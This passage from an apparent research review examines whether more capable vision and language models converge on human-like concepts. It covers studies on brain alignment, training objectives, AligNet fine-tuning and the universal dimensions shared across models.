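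The evidence for language models is similar, with some caveats. Most of the studies of scale in the review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* found that larger models predict brain activity better. But one found that this advantage shrank or even reversed when it compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design. Larger models give the regression used to predict brain activity more variables, whatever they have learned. Another study found that training on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, predicted brain activity nearly as well as training on billions, although the models with more training predicted text better.

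Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, studied separate aspects of meaning by having 20 people and five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rate 766 Chinese words on ten properties, including space, time, emotion, animacy and causality. The words came from stories that a volunteer told in a scanner that recorded the brain's magnetic activity. Later, 22 listeners heard the stories in the same scanner. Hong and colleagues then tested how well each set of ratings explained the link between the speaker's brain activity and the listeners'.

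They ranked the models by estimated size. Agreement with human ratings rose with rank for every property except emotion and animacy. Model and human ratings also overlapped more in what they explained of the brain data as rank rose, for every property except emotion and causality. Emotion was the only property that improved on neither test.

Hong and colleagues suggest that emotion depends on bodily and social experience that text cannot supply. That is plausible, but the emotion scale was also unusual. Raters scored emotion from very negative to very positive, and the brain analysis rescaled those scores to the same range as the other properties. A word like "funeral" would therefore get the lowest value, which on every other scale means that the property is absent. This could have weakened the brain result for emotion, though not the result for ratings. The study also compared models' answers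 rather than their internal activity, and it covered only five models, the newest from 2025. It found that human-likeness stalled on a few properties but did not fall, which is good evidence that improvement can be uneven.

### When the measure is at fault

A falling score may mean only that the test measures the wrong thing. The fall that Kumar and colleagues found is the most likely example. They used small image patches so that judges would attend to blur and noise instead of meaning. Neither a person nor a good classifier needs such details to decide whether a photograph shows a dog. If better classifiers ignored the distortions, their scores would fall without any loss of human concepts.

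Kumar and colleagues tested this explanation and found no correlation between a network's score and its sensitivity to distortions, so the cause of their inverted U remains unknown. Whatever the cause, the result has little bearing on whether networks have a human-like concept of a dog.

The falls that Linsley and colleagues found are harder to dismiss. A monkey's visual cortex is a useful guide to a person's, but monkeys lack human concepts such as "taxi", so a network could fit human concepts better while fitting monkey neurons worse. That can't be the whole explanation, because a similar reversal appears in comparisons with maps that people drew of useful image regions. But people highlighted the regions they thought were useful, and they may not know what their own recognition depends on.

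Measured human-likeness also depends on where researchers look inside a model. In *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, Fukiage (2026) studied 25 models that generate images or videos by removing noise step by step. People rated faces and rendered scenes before and after an alteration, such as turning the eyes and mouth upside down, and Fukiage measured how much the alteration increased each model's prediction error. Models whose error rose more overall also tended to be closer to people's judgments of which alterations looked worst. Within a model, though, the match with people's judgments peaked at an earlier step than the overall increase in error did. A researcher who measured every model at the step where its error rose most would therefore underestimate how human-like it was.

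Faulty measures can hide a fall as well as create the appearance of one. CKA and regression can both overstate the human-likeness of large networks, so a true decline could look like a plateau or even a rise. Doubt about the measures is therefore a reason to draw weaker conclusions from any trend, including those that favour the hypothesis.

### The same features with different weights

A network can also become less human-like without losing a single human concept, because judgments of similarity depend on how much each feature counts. Take a lemon, a cherry and a yellow toy taxi. Suppose that two learners both know perfectly well which of these are fruit and which are yellow. Each learner measures similarity by adding up the weights of the features that two objects share:

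$$s = w_{\text{kind}} \times [\text{same kind}] + w_{\text{colour}} \times [\text{same colour}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. One learner gives kind a weight of 0.8 and colour a weight of 0.2, and the other reverses them.

| | Kind 0.8, colour 0.2 | Kind 0.2, colour 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Lemon and cherry | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Lemon and taxi | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Cherry and taxi | 0 | 0 |
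| Odd one out | Taxi | Cherry |

Most people would presumably pick the taxi. If a network's weight on kind fell from 0.8 to 0.2 as it became more capable, and its weight on colour rose correspondingly, its answer would change when the two weights crossed at 0.5. Its agreement with people on triplets like this one would then drop from complete to zero. The network would still represent everything about fruit and colour that it did before, and a researcher could restore the human answer by changing the two weights.

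A fall of this kind would count against the Platonic view but not against the theory of natural latents. Real networks show something like it, since fitted maps closed part of the gap in the odd-one-out work described earlier.

However, changed weighting is a poor explanation for the fall in how well networks predict monkey neurons. Those scores come from a regression, which fits its own weights and so should undo most changes of this sort. But the procedure compresses each network's activity before fitting the regression, and this may discard a feature whose weight has become very small. Otherwise, a fall in the score suggests that information the neurons carry has become harder to extract from the network's activity with a weighted sum.

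Fitted maps can also make quite different networks look equally human. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this with 20 vision models and the THINGS collection of human odd-one-out choices. They fitted a linear map to each model so that it predicted the human choices as well as possible. Then they used one model in place of the human population to generate artificial choices, with about as much inconsistency as real people show. They refitted all 20 models to these choices and checked which one predicted them best.

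A reliable method would nearly always identify the model that had generated the choices. This one did so less than 80 per cent of the time, even with 4.2 million artificial choices to learn from, and less than half the time with 100,000. Guessing would be right 5 per cent of the time, so the method does work to some extent. Its errors followed a pattern, in that it often picked one version of CLIP when another model had generated the choices.

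The maps in this experiment could blend existing features into new ones as well as re-weight them. Plain re-weighting uses one number per feature, or 1,000 numbers for a network with 1,000 features, while a full linear map uses a million. With the fruit, a full map might combine a detector for stalks and a detector for shiny plastic into something that passes for "kind", even if the network had never grouped objects that way. Avitan and Golan found that the more flexible the map, the better it predicted people but the worse it was at identifying the right model. With the most flexible maps, several models came close to the limit set by human disagreement, and no single model was significantly better than all the rest.

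A flat trend in fitted scores doesn't prove that human-likeness stayed the same while raw similarity fell, because the fitting may have erased real differences between the models. A stricter check would allow only one weight per feature and test the result on unfamiliar kinds of images at each level of capability.

### Shortcuts and alien concepts

Linsley and colleagues instead think the falls they found occurred because accurate networks rely on cues that people ignore. They mapped the pixels that mattered to a vision transformer, a common type of image network, and found that many were in watermarks and backgrounds instead of the object. Researchers call such cues shortcuts. If most of the taxi photographs in a dataset came from one photo agency, its watermark would predict the label "taxi" very well but wouldn't help a network recognize taxis on the street.

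A watermark is a regularity of the dataset and carries almost no information about taxis. A network that depends on it is less capable than its score suggests, so a fall in human-likeness caused by watermarks mainly shows that ImageNet accuracy is a bad measure of capability. Backgrounds are a harder case because boats really do tend to be on water, so a network that uses the water to recognise a boat has learned something true about the world. People recognise boats differently, and human-likeness scores don't distinguish this difference from a mistake.

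Shortcuts that work only on one dataset should stop helping on harder or differently collected images. But Linsley and colleagues found similar reversals when they measured accuracy on more challenging versions of ImageNet, so dataset quirks probably don't fully explain them. They also found that size, depth, type of architecture and diversity of training data did not explain which of the more accurate networks still matched the brain well. This is some evidence against the view that more varied data alone will bring the human features back.

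Linsley and colleagues restored human-like features by training networks to label images while also keeping their maps of important pixels close to human ones. The resulting networks relied on more human-like image regions, predicted the activity of monkey neurons significantly better and responded to adversarial attacks in a more human-like way. The networks could therefore learn human-like features, but ordinary training had not led them to do so. This counts against the strong convergence claim that ordinary training should be enough. It leaves the limited-stock reading mostly intact because, under that reading, a learner's task should influence which abstractions it picks up.

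Finally, human-likeness could fall because networks move on to crisp concepts that people don't have, as Olah imagined. Linsley and colleagues come close to saying this when they call the new strategies novel and often inscrutable. But their maps don't establish this, because they show where in an image the useful information is, not what the network detects there. If two networks both depend on a dog's fur, one could be detecting the breed and the other a meaningless pattern in the texture.

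To show that a network has an alien concept, researchers would need to find a feature that improves its predictions on new kinds of data, that no combination of human concepts can replace, and that isn't a shortcut. They would also need to check whether the network still had the human concept. A network with both an alien concept and "dog" would fit the limited-stock reading, but one that recognised animals as well as people do and had no recoverable concept of "dog" would be a serious problem for every version of the hypothesis. Systems that clearly surpass people are a better place to look for either kind of network than image classifiers with about human accuracy.

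### How far a fall should shift the odds

How much a fall should change someone's mind depends on how strongly each view predicted it and on how far the measure can be trusted. Some invented numbers show how these interact. Call the claim that there is a unique set of natural abstractions the strong hypothesis, and suppose it gives a fall a probability of 0.1. Suppose the contingent view, on which convergence depends on shared data and pressures, gives it a probability of 0.6. Someone who starts with even odds and then sees a fall should update to

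$$P(\text{strong} \mid \text{fall}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.14$$

That is a drop from 50 to 14 per cent on a single result. But it assumes that the measure is sound. Suppose instead that there is a one-half chance that the measure misleads, in which case a fall has a probability of 0.5 whichever view is right. The probability of a fall is then

$$0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.30$$

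under the strong hypothesis and

$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.55$$

under the contingent view. The strong hypothesis now drops only to 0.30 / 0.85, or about 35 per cent. The fall also casts some suspicion on the measure itself, since the chance that it misleads rises from 50 to about 59 per cent.

Repeating the same doubtful test doesn't help much. If two studies find a fall using the same measure, and that measure misleads in both cases or in neither, the probability of the strong hypothesis drops to about 30 per cent. A single fall on a measure with only a one-in-ten chance of misleading would lower it to about 19 per cent. Developing better measures would therefore do more to settle the question than testing more networks with the old ones.

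A fall counts much less against the limited-stock reading. Under that reading, raw similarity can drift down as models acquire other useful abstractions, so the probability of a fall might be 0.4. Given the same doubts about the measure, a fall would lower the reading's probability, weighed against the contingent view, from 50 to only 45 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies to studies that find no fall. If there is a one-half chance that the measure is misleading, such a result has a probability of 0.70 under the strong hypothesis and 0.45 under the contingent view, and it raises the probability of the strong hypothesis from 50 to about 61 per cent. The monkey recordings show a fall and the human brain scans do not. If the two measures fail independently, one result of each kind leaves the strong hypothesis at about 46 per cent.

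## What dependence on the training objective shows

Linsley and colleagues recovered human-like features by changing what they trained their networks to do. That result points to a more general argument against the hypothesis, which doesn't depend on whether human-likeness rises or falls with capability:

1. If the world fixed the concepts, capable learners would acquire the same ones whatever their training objective.
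2. In practice, the objective makes a large difference to how human-like a model's representations are.
3. So the world alone does not fix the concepts.

Premise 1 matters most here, particularly the meaning of "capable". A network that is perfect at telling whether a photograph is upside down must represent where skies and floors usually go, but it gains little from representing the difference between a dog and a wolf. If "capable" means good at whatever the objective rewards, premise 1 is false on any sensible version of the hypothesis. If it means good at predicting the world in general, premise 1 follows from the unique-set reading, but many of the networks that support premise 2 are not capable in that sense.

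Premise 2 also has a weakness, because it assumes that a change in a human-likeness score means a change in concepts. In the lemon, cherry and taxi example, we saw that a score can fall sharply when only the weights on two features change.

### The same network with different objectives

Much of the early evidence comes from *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), which compared the odd-one-out choices of neural networks with those of people. Versions of ResNet-50, a standard image network, varied substantially in their agreement with people when trained with different objectives. Changing the architecture while keeping the objective the same hardly affected agreement, even though some architectures were much better at labelling photographs. The number of parameters made no visible difference either.

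Among the networks trained without labels, agreement with people also depended on the objective. It was lowest for Jigsaw, which learns to put the shuffled pieces of a picture back in order, and RotNet, which learns to tell how far a picture is rotated. SimCLR and MoCo-v2, which learn to tell matching pairs of images from non-matching ones, agreed with people more closely than three networks that learn from matching pairs alone, although those three did better on ImageNet.

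Training data also had a large effect. With a fitted linear map, the models trained on images with captions, and one trained on a very large private collection of labelled photographs, agreed with people on 60 to 61.5 per cent of triplets. Because people disagree with each other, the highest achievable score was about 67 per cent, and a model built directly from people's choices reached 64. The captioned collections ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, but their size had little effect on the score, so the researchers doubted that more data of the same kind would close the gap.

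Later work supports the claim about objectives better than the claim that size doesn't matter. Gokce and Schrimpf found that behavioural match kept growing with training computation, though very slowly, but they measured which objects a network confuses, not how it judges similarity. A better-controlled experiment has since confirmed that the objective matters, with a surprising result.

Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, trained networks from scratch on the same ImageNet photographs with the same settings, changing only the labels. To make the labels, they found the direction along which an existing network's representations of the photographs varied most and split the photographs in half along it. They did the same for the next two directions, which gave eight classes. Each label carries three bits,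 compared with about ten for a label from ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

The eight-class network matched human similarity judgments better than the 1,000-class network and every pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP and the more recent DINOv3. It was closer to human judgments than the 1,000-class network on 82 per cent of the 1,854 objects in THINGS. Training with coarse classes on about 1 per cent of the photographs still produced a better match than 1,000-class training on all of them.

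This strongly supports premise 2, since only the labels differed between the eight-class and 1,000-class networks. It also counts against the view that human-likeness follows capability. A network that has learned eight broad groups will be far worse than CLIP at most things people want from a vision model, and Mehta and Bonner accept that recognising particular kinds of object takes further learning.

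But the result also favours the hypothesis in one respect. Coarse labels based on raw pixels, which mostly reflect brightness and contrast, made networks match the brain less well than untrained ones. The labels that worked followed the main directions of variation in what networks had already learned about photographs, and the trends were similar when the labels came from DINOv3, which learns without human labels. So broad human-like groups seem to lie along the main directions in which photographs differ, roughly as natural abstractions should, at least in collections of photographs that people chose to take.

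### What makes language models human-like

Nearly all language models are first trained to predict the next word, so researchers can't compare training objectives among them as they can among vision models. But they can compare models before and after instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and good responses.

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, tested 77 openly available models on the names of 128 objects from THINGS. They asked each model 35,000 questions of the form "which is more similar to a lion, a banjo or a car?" and used the answers to build a map of the objects. Then they rotated and rescaled the map to fit one derived from human choices, and scored the model by the share of the variation in the human map that its map explained.

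A regression estimated how much each design choice contributed once it had allowed for the others. These were the significant factors:

| Design choice | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 0.13 |
| Width of the feed-forward layers | 0.049 |
| Width of the main representation | 0.048 |
| Length of text the model can take in | 0.042 |
| Number of attention heads | −0.045 |
| Training on images as well as text | −0.102 |

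Parameter count and the amount of training text each correlated with human-likeness, at 0.45 and 0.33, but neither was a significant predictor once the regression included the other factors. Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor for these objects. It was again a strong predictor, with a coefficient of 0.235, when Studdiford and colleagues repeated the work with 213 emotion words.

Instruction tuning may raise the scores at least partly by making models better at answering questions, so the effect doesn't prove that predicting text leaves out human concepts and that tuning adds them. The scores come from answers to questions. If a model without instruction tuning often ignores the question or picks the first option, the map built from its answers will be noisy even if its internal representation of lions and banjos is excellent. Scores on a test of instruction-following correlated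 with human-likeness at 0.68, as expected under this explanation. Comparing internal activity before and after tuning would be a fairer test, but Studdiford and colleagues avoided this because nobody knows which part to compare across such different models.

The comparison is also correlational, and developers who tune their models carefully probably do other things carefully too. The negative coefficient for images is uncertain because few of the models were trained on images.

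For a few model families, Studdiford and colleagues could compare the same model at successive stages of tuning. Human-likeness rose when developers trained a model on example answers and on preferences between answers. It changed less when they rewarded answers that a computer could check. So few models provide only weak evidence, but the pattern suggests that information about how people respond helps more than pressure to be correct. This is what we would expect if convergence depends on human-made data. The high score of FastText, a small and much older system that learns a fixed list of numbers for each word from text, also fits that view. OpenAI's far more capable GPT-5.4 scored below some open models that do much worse on standard tests.

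### Training human-likeness in

If ordinary objectives fall short, developers can add human similarity judgments to the training. The most thorough attempt is the version of *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* published in *Nature* in November 2025. People have given far too few judgments to retrain a large vision model directly, so the researchers multiplied them in three steps.

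They started with a large vision model and fitted a linear map so that the model's similarities reproduced human choices on THINGS, including how divided people were over each triplet. This "teacher" matched people's choices on 61.7 per cent of new triplets, against a ceiling of 66.7 per cent. They then used the teacher to judge ten million triplets of ImageNet photographs, each with two images from one cluster of similar photographs and one from another. They called this set of judgments AligNet and fine-tuned a range of other vision models to reproduce it.

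The researchers collected new odd-one-out choices at several levels of abstraction to see where the models had differed from people. The gap was largest at the broadest level, where the three images came from very different categories. Before fine-tuning, the models agreed with the majority human choice on 36 to 57 per cent of these triplets, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Afterwards they agreed on 66 to 69 per cent. Individual people agreed with one another on only 62 per cent, but the models could exceed this because they were compared with the majority choice. On subtle distinctions within a category, most models had scored between 46 and 58 per cent, and fine-tuning raised this to between 59 and 63. Ordinary classifiers were already close to the best possible score when the task was only to pick the image from a different class.

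Fine-tuning also made the model's uncertainty more human-like. Before fine-tuning, a model's uncertainty on the broadest triplets had little or no relation to how long people took to answer. Afterward, the correlation was about 0.5.

This pattern makes sense given how classifiers are trained. The objective penalises a network equally for calling a dog a fish and for calling it a truck, if the network is equally confident in both mistakes, so it doesn't require dogs to be closer to fish than to trucks. In one classifier, lizards ended up near certain plants and fruits because they had similar textures, colours or backgrounds, and fine-tuning moved them towards other animals. Mehta and Bonner's coarse labels probably work for the same reason, since they force a network to get the broadest groups right. The two results suggest that the objective most affects the overall layout of concepts, and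 that many different objectives produce the finer boundaries.

### Do the gains count for the hypothesis or against it?

Developers have to train models to be human-like, which is evidence against the strong claim that any capable learner becomes human-like by itself. Two of Google's general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well on the new triplets as the better vision models, but substantially worse than the fine-tuned ones. As of 2025, broad training had not been enough to match the human-likeness that fine-tuning produced.

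Yet fine-tuning made the models better at other tasks. When four models were given one labelled example per category from each of ten sets of photographs, fine-tuning improved accuracy in 32 of the 40 cases, and one model became 2.7 times as accurate at recognising breeds of pet. Accuracy also rose on tests where the training and test photographs show different subgroups of a category, and by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify.

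The improvement suggests that human similarity judgments carry information that the network had missed and could use. If the judgments were arbitrary, forcing the network to respect them should have done nothing for its performance, or made it worse by using up capacity. This fits the link that Yu and colleagues found between brain match and accuracy. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), Mahner, Lam and colleagues also found that post-training on human similarity made the features of eight out of nine models recur more in other vision models.

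However, the evidence is weaker than it looks because people wrote the answers to the tests. For example, a network trained on some kinds of animal and tested on whether it recognises other kinds should do better if it has learned the human category "animal", whether or not that category reflects anything in nature. Tests whose answers don't depend on human labels would be more informative, such as predicting which stack of objects will fall over or which species have similar genomes.

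The teacher could also be responsible for some of the gains, since it was a large model and smaller models often improve by imitating larger ones. Imitating the same teacher explains why models trained with different objectives resembled one another much more after fine-tuning, so that increase in similarity shouldn't count as independent evidence of convergence.

Gains in general ability don't always follow, either. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3-VL, a model that takes in images and text. They trained it to give the human choice for each triplet, with a short reason based on whichever of 66 features of human similarity judgments had mattered most. The largest model improved from 53.2 to 57.6 per cent on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, but fell from 87.4 to 83.9 per cent on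 MMBench, a broader test of visual skills. The two smaller models also improved on MMMU and fell on MMBench, though one fall was tiny. The training data included about 228,000 ordinary examples, which may account for some of the gain.

The gains are modest evidence for human-compatibility, because arbitrary groupings would be unlikely to help so often. They provide little evidence for convergence, because the networks didn't find the groupings without help.

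### Do narrow objectives explain the differences?

A defender of the hypothesis can answer that most of these networks never had to model the world. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes two agents that make the same predictions, but an ImageNet classifier predicts only a label. The theorem doesn't imply that the classifier must contain the natural latents of everything else in the photograph, so its failure to develop human concepts is unsurprising.

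This is correct as a defence of the theorem, and it fits some of the evidence. The puzzle-solving networks Jigsaw and RotNet were among the least human-like, and single-task networks in Mahner and colleagues' collection shared few features with other models. But an objective with eight classes produced more human-like representations than one with 1,000, which would be unexpected if narrowness were the main problem. Human-likeness in that experiment depended on which distinctions the objective rewarded.

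A defender of the hypothesis can accept this dependence by adopting the limited-stock reading, on which the objective selects among the available abstractions or changes their weights. This reading can be tested, because concepts that a network has but gives little weight should be easy to recover. In the 2022 work, fitting a linear map reduced the differences between networks trained with different objectives, as one would expect if the networks shared many features but weighted them differently. This support is limited because a flexible map can also make different networks look alike, as Avitan and Golan showed.

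Better support comes from a case where nobody changed the model. The largest Qwen3-VL model agreed with people on 37 per cent of triplets when E and colleagues asked for an immediate answer, and on 55 per cent when they let it reason step by step first. Fine-tuning on human judgments added less than a further percentage point for that model, compared with three to five points for the two smaller ones. The largest model evidently already had much of the relevant knowledge but didn't use it in its immediate answers. Even with reasoning and fine-tuning, its agreement remained well below the ceiling of about 69 per cent.

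### Is broad prediction the fair test?

The most ambitious reply is that dependence on the objective will fade as objectives become broader. It rests on Huh and colleagues' argument that as tasks are added, fewer representations suit all of them.

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained models on seven geometric tasks in an artificial world made up of the coordinates of 5,075 cities. The models were trained by next-token prediction, as language models are. Models trained on different single tasks represented the cities in clearly different ways. Models trained on several tasks developed similar layouts, even when two models had no tasks in common.

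This is the best direct evidence for the reply, and it resembles Wentworth's 2021 proposal to train a learner in a world whose structure is already known. The objective mattered a great deal for narrow learners and much less for broad ones, and shared tasks cannot explain the agreement. But the world is tiny, and all seven tasks were geometric questions about the same coordinates. The dispute is about whether photographs or ordinary life have a comparably small set of underlying quantities. Adding tasks also doesn't always help. Park found that, even after broad training, certain tasks interfered with the models' ability to fit new cities into their existing layout during later training.

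*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) compared 64 general-purpose vision models on 23 sets of images to test whether pairs of models that are relatively similar on one set are also relatively similar on another. This consistency depended mainly on the training objective, and little on architecture or size. It was highest among models that learned from images without labels or captions. Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis can take some comfort from that, because these models had the least human labelling in their training. However, all 64 models had learned from large and varied datasets, and the objective still clearly affected how consistent their similarities were.

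There may also be a limit to how much the dependence on the training objective can shrink. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) derives a bound on how similar two models' local neighbourhoods can become, given how they were trained. If bounds of this kind are tight for large models, broader data alone won't remove the dependence, and the objectives will have to become more alike.

### When the replies explain too much

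Each reply is reasonable, but together they can protect the hypothesis from any result. If a network isn't human-like, a defender can say its objective was too narrow. If the objective was broad, the defender can say it selected other abstractions from the stock. If a fitted map can't recover the human ones, the defender can say the training still wasn't broad enough. The hypothesis can't predict human-likeness if its defenders decide how broad an objective is only after seeing the human-likeness score.

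The remedy is to define breadth separately. For example, researchers could count how many unfamiliar tasks a simple classifier can solve using the network's representation, and choose the tasks without reference to human categories. The reply then makes a prediction that could fail, which is that human-likeness should depend less on the objective as breadth increases. If $h_o(b)$ is the human-likeness of a model trained with objective $o$ to breadth $b$, and there are $m$ objectives, the dependence is the variance

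$$V(b) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{o=1}^{m}\left(h_o(b)-\bar{h}(b)\right)^2$$

where $\bar{h}(b)$ is the average over objectives. The hypothesis needs $V(b)$ to shrink and the average to stay high or rise. Some invented odd-one-out scores show why both conditions matter:

| | Objective A | Objective B | Objective C | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow training | 40 | 48 | 56 | 48 | 42.7 |
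| Broad training, case 1 | 58 | 60 | 62 | 60 | 2.7 |
| Broad training, case 2 | 43 | 45 | 47 | 45 | 2.7 |
| Broad training, case 3 | 50 | 58 | 66 | 58 | 42.7 |

Case 1 would support both convergence and human-compatibility. In case 2, the scores end up similar but low, so the models may be converging on something other than human concepts. In case 3, broad training makes every model more human-like, but the objective matters as much as before, as we would expect from the dependence on shared pressures.

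A fair version of this experiment would train models on the same images or text for every objective, without using human similarity judgments. It would exclude instruction tuning and AligNet, because both supply the human-likeness that the experiment is meant to detect. Park's experiment with cities comes closest to meeting these conditions, but it involves no human concepts, so it can only test whether representations converge.

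Which score to use depends on which version of the hypothesis is being tested. The Platonic view predicts that the variance of raw similarity scores will shrink. The limited-stock reading allows raw scores to keep varying with the objective, so its defenders should instead predict that a simple map with one weight per feature will find the same human concepts in every sufficiently broad model. If broad models trained on the same data each lacked a different set of everyday concepts, and no such map could recover them, selection by the objective would no longer be an adequate defense of the hypothesis.

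## Whether the features that models share are the ones humans use

Models could agree closely with one another and still not share human concepts. Most comparisons cannot rule this out, because they give each model a single score for its similarity to other models or to people. In a more direct test, researchers split each model's representations into features, separate the features that recur in other models from those that don't, and check which ones people use. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, the recurring features should be the human ones. If models agree only because developers train them in similar ways, the recurring features could easily be meaningless to people.

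This tests whether the features that models converge on are also the ones humans use, but it cannot show why models and humans share them. The cause could be the structure of the world or people's choices about what to photograph.

### Splitting a model into dimensions

Mahner and colleagues ran this test on 162 vision models. They gave every model the same 22,248 photographs, twelve for each of the 1,854 objects in THINGS, and recorded the activity in its last layer but one. From this activity they calculated a similarity between 0 and 1 for each pair of photographs. They then searched for 50 dimensions that together came as close as possible to reproducing those similarities:

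$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{50} w_{ik}\,w_{jk}, \qquad w_{ik} \ge 0$$

where $w_{ik}$ is the value of photograph $i$ on dimension $k$. Two photographs count as similar if they have high values on the same dimensions. Because no value can be negative, dimensions never cancel one another out, and a researcher can find out what a dimension represents by looking at the photographs with the highest values. In one case these were nearly all close-ups of prepared food, and in another they were round objects such as dials and wheels.

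Mahner and colleagues then measured how often each dimension reappears in other models. They compared two dimensions by the squared cosine of their lists of values, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if no photograph has a positive value on both. For each pair of models, they matched the two sets of 50 dimensions one to one so that the total agreement was as high as possible. They corrected each score for chance by shuffling the photographs, much as Gröger and colleagues did for whole models. A dimension's universality is its average corrected score over the other 161 models, so model-specific dimensions score low.

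"Universal" here means more widely shared than other dimensions. The 8,100 dimensions scored between almost zero and 0.54. Repeated decompositions of the same model typically agreed to only about 0.84, which makes that the realistic maximum, and the most widely shared dimension reached 64 per cent of it.

### What the shared dimensions represent

Mahner and colleagues chose 1,059 representative dimensions and showed online participants 64 photographs with high values on each. The participants decided whether the photographs shared a concept, a visual appearance, both or neither. They found no common property in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions and 4 per cent of the most universal. In 80 per cent of the most universal dimensions, they found a shared concept, with or without a shared appearance.

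This is good evidence that the shared dimensions are human-compatible, because the universality scores involve no human judgments. If models mainly shared quirks of their training, we would expect many of the most universal dimensions to make no sense to people.

The participants often disagreed about the labels. For a typical dimension, two halves of the group chose the same majority label only 57 per cent of the time. But a check that didn't rely on participants gave the same pattern. The more universal a dimension was, the better the meanings of the object names predicted it, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.68 for two measures of meaning. Universality was unrelated to how well simple visual properties, such as colour and contrast, predicted a dimension.

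The more universal dimensions were also easier to interpret at all three earlier depths that Mahner and colleagues tested, so the result doesn't depend on using a classifier's last layers, where one would most expect to find categories. The link between universality and concepts was weaker in the early layers, with a correlation of 0.26 compared with 0.61 near the end.

### Human judgments and monkey neurons

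Models with more universal dimensions matched human odd-one-out choices better (correlation 0.76) and better predicted the activity of neurons in the object-recognition region of two macaques (correlation 0.74).

To check that the universal dimensions were responsible, Mahner and colleagues split each model's dimensions into a more universal half and a less universal half. The more universal half alone matched 42 per cent of human choices, and the less universal half matched 37 per cent. Guessing would match 33 per cent, so the more universal half's margin over chance was more than twice as large. It was still far below the ceiling of about 67 per cent set by disagreement among humans.

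The correlation with human choices is less impressive given the photographs used. THINGS is organised by everyday object categories, so any dimension that follows those categories will tend to look human. After an adjustment for how closely each model's dimensions followed the categories, the correlation with human choices fell to 0.58, while the correlation with monkey neurons hardly changed. Mahner and colleagues also tried to measure whether models share dimensions within a category, such as differences between one dog and another, but twelve photographs per object were too few, and the scores were almost the same as for shuffled images.

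Untrained networks, which have random weights, also shared dimensions with one another, and the networks that shared more of them matched human choices better, with a correlation of 0.67. They matched human choices only 35 per cent of the time on average, barely better than guessing, so most of the match in trained networks clearly comes from learning. But the correlation suggests that some of the link between universality and human judgment comes from the designs of the networks and the statistics of the images. Untrained networks showed no such link for monkey neurons, so the neural result is better evidence that learning matters.

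Even the trained models contained many features that people would not recognise. Removing a model-specific dimension damaged the reconstruction of a model's similarities about as much as removing a universal one. A model can therefore have many human features and still rely just as much on features that people cannot interpret when judging similarity, which is also a problem for interpretability. These results fit the limited-stock reading and the theory of natural latents, but not the Platonic prediction that whole similarity structures will converge.

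### Better models did not share more

If capable learners converge on natural abstractions, more capable models should have more universal dimensions. But universality had essentially no relation to ImageNet accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.04 across the 101 models with known accuracy. Its correlation with parameter count was 0.08 across all 162 models.

Untrained networks scored an average of 0.047 when Mahner and colleagues compared them with the trained models, only a little above the 0.030 for random noise. The collection also included 25 networks with the same design and training images, each trained on a single task. Their average scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.12 depending on the type of task, compared with a median of 0.22 for the whole collection. Recognising objects or scenes produced the most universal dimensions, and tasks about flat image properties, such as removing noise,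 produced the least universal ones.

A defender of the hypothesis can therefore argue that breadth brings convergence up to a point, and that most models in the collection had already reached it. ImageNet accuracy is also a narrow measure of capability. This defence is reasonable, but the models stopped converging at scores far below the 0.84 that a model gets when compared with itself. We would expect such a low plateau if models share what their similar training gives them and don't come to share more as they improve.

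Training images may also matter. In a separate comparison of four networks with the same design and objective, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, the one trained on scenes scored 0.086, and the two trained on varied objects scored 0.102 and 0.106. The datasets also differed in size, so the comparison is only suggestive. The 25 single-task networks were trained on their own set of images, which may account for some of their low scores.

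Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single choice of architecture, objective or data explains universality. Their comparison of 64 models supports this well for architecture, but their evidence on objectives is weaker. Among ten networks trained without labels, those that learned by comparing or grouping images scored considerably higher than those trained on tasks such as solving jigsaws, though with so few networks the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The comparison therefore does little to weaken the evidence that objectives affect human-likeness.

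### Making models more human

Mahner and colleagues also examined nine models before and after AligNet fine-tuning on human similarity judgments. If the features that models share are the ones humans use, making a model more human-like should also make it more like models that never received this fine-tuning. Eight of the nine models did become more like them.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average universality | 0.203 | 0.258 |
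| Match with human choices | 48% | 58% |
| Correlation with monkey neurons | 0.352 | 0.404 |

This is stronger evidence than a correlation across existing models, because the researchers compared the same models before and after a change. But the nine models could have picked up common machine features from the AligNet teacher along with the human ones. Fine-tuning the same models on the teacher without its human adjustment would show how much of the rise came from that adjustment.

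The largest gap in the evidence is the narrow range of models and images. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their collection favours models suited to tasks that people find useful, and that the photographs show everyday objects. The hypothesis is about a wide variety of learners, but people build vision models to sort images in ways they find useful. The method can also miss features that a network stores in overlapping form, so some of the uninterpretable dimensions may be mixtures of features that would make sense separately.

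### A small core or a large one

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) compared shared features directly with human brains. They examined more than 200,000 dimensions from all parts of a range of networks, and used brain scans of eight people who had looked at the same 872 photographs. For each dimension, they measured how well other networks predicted it and how well the brain scans did.

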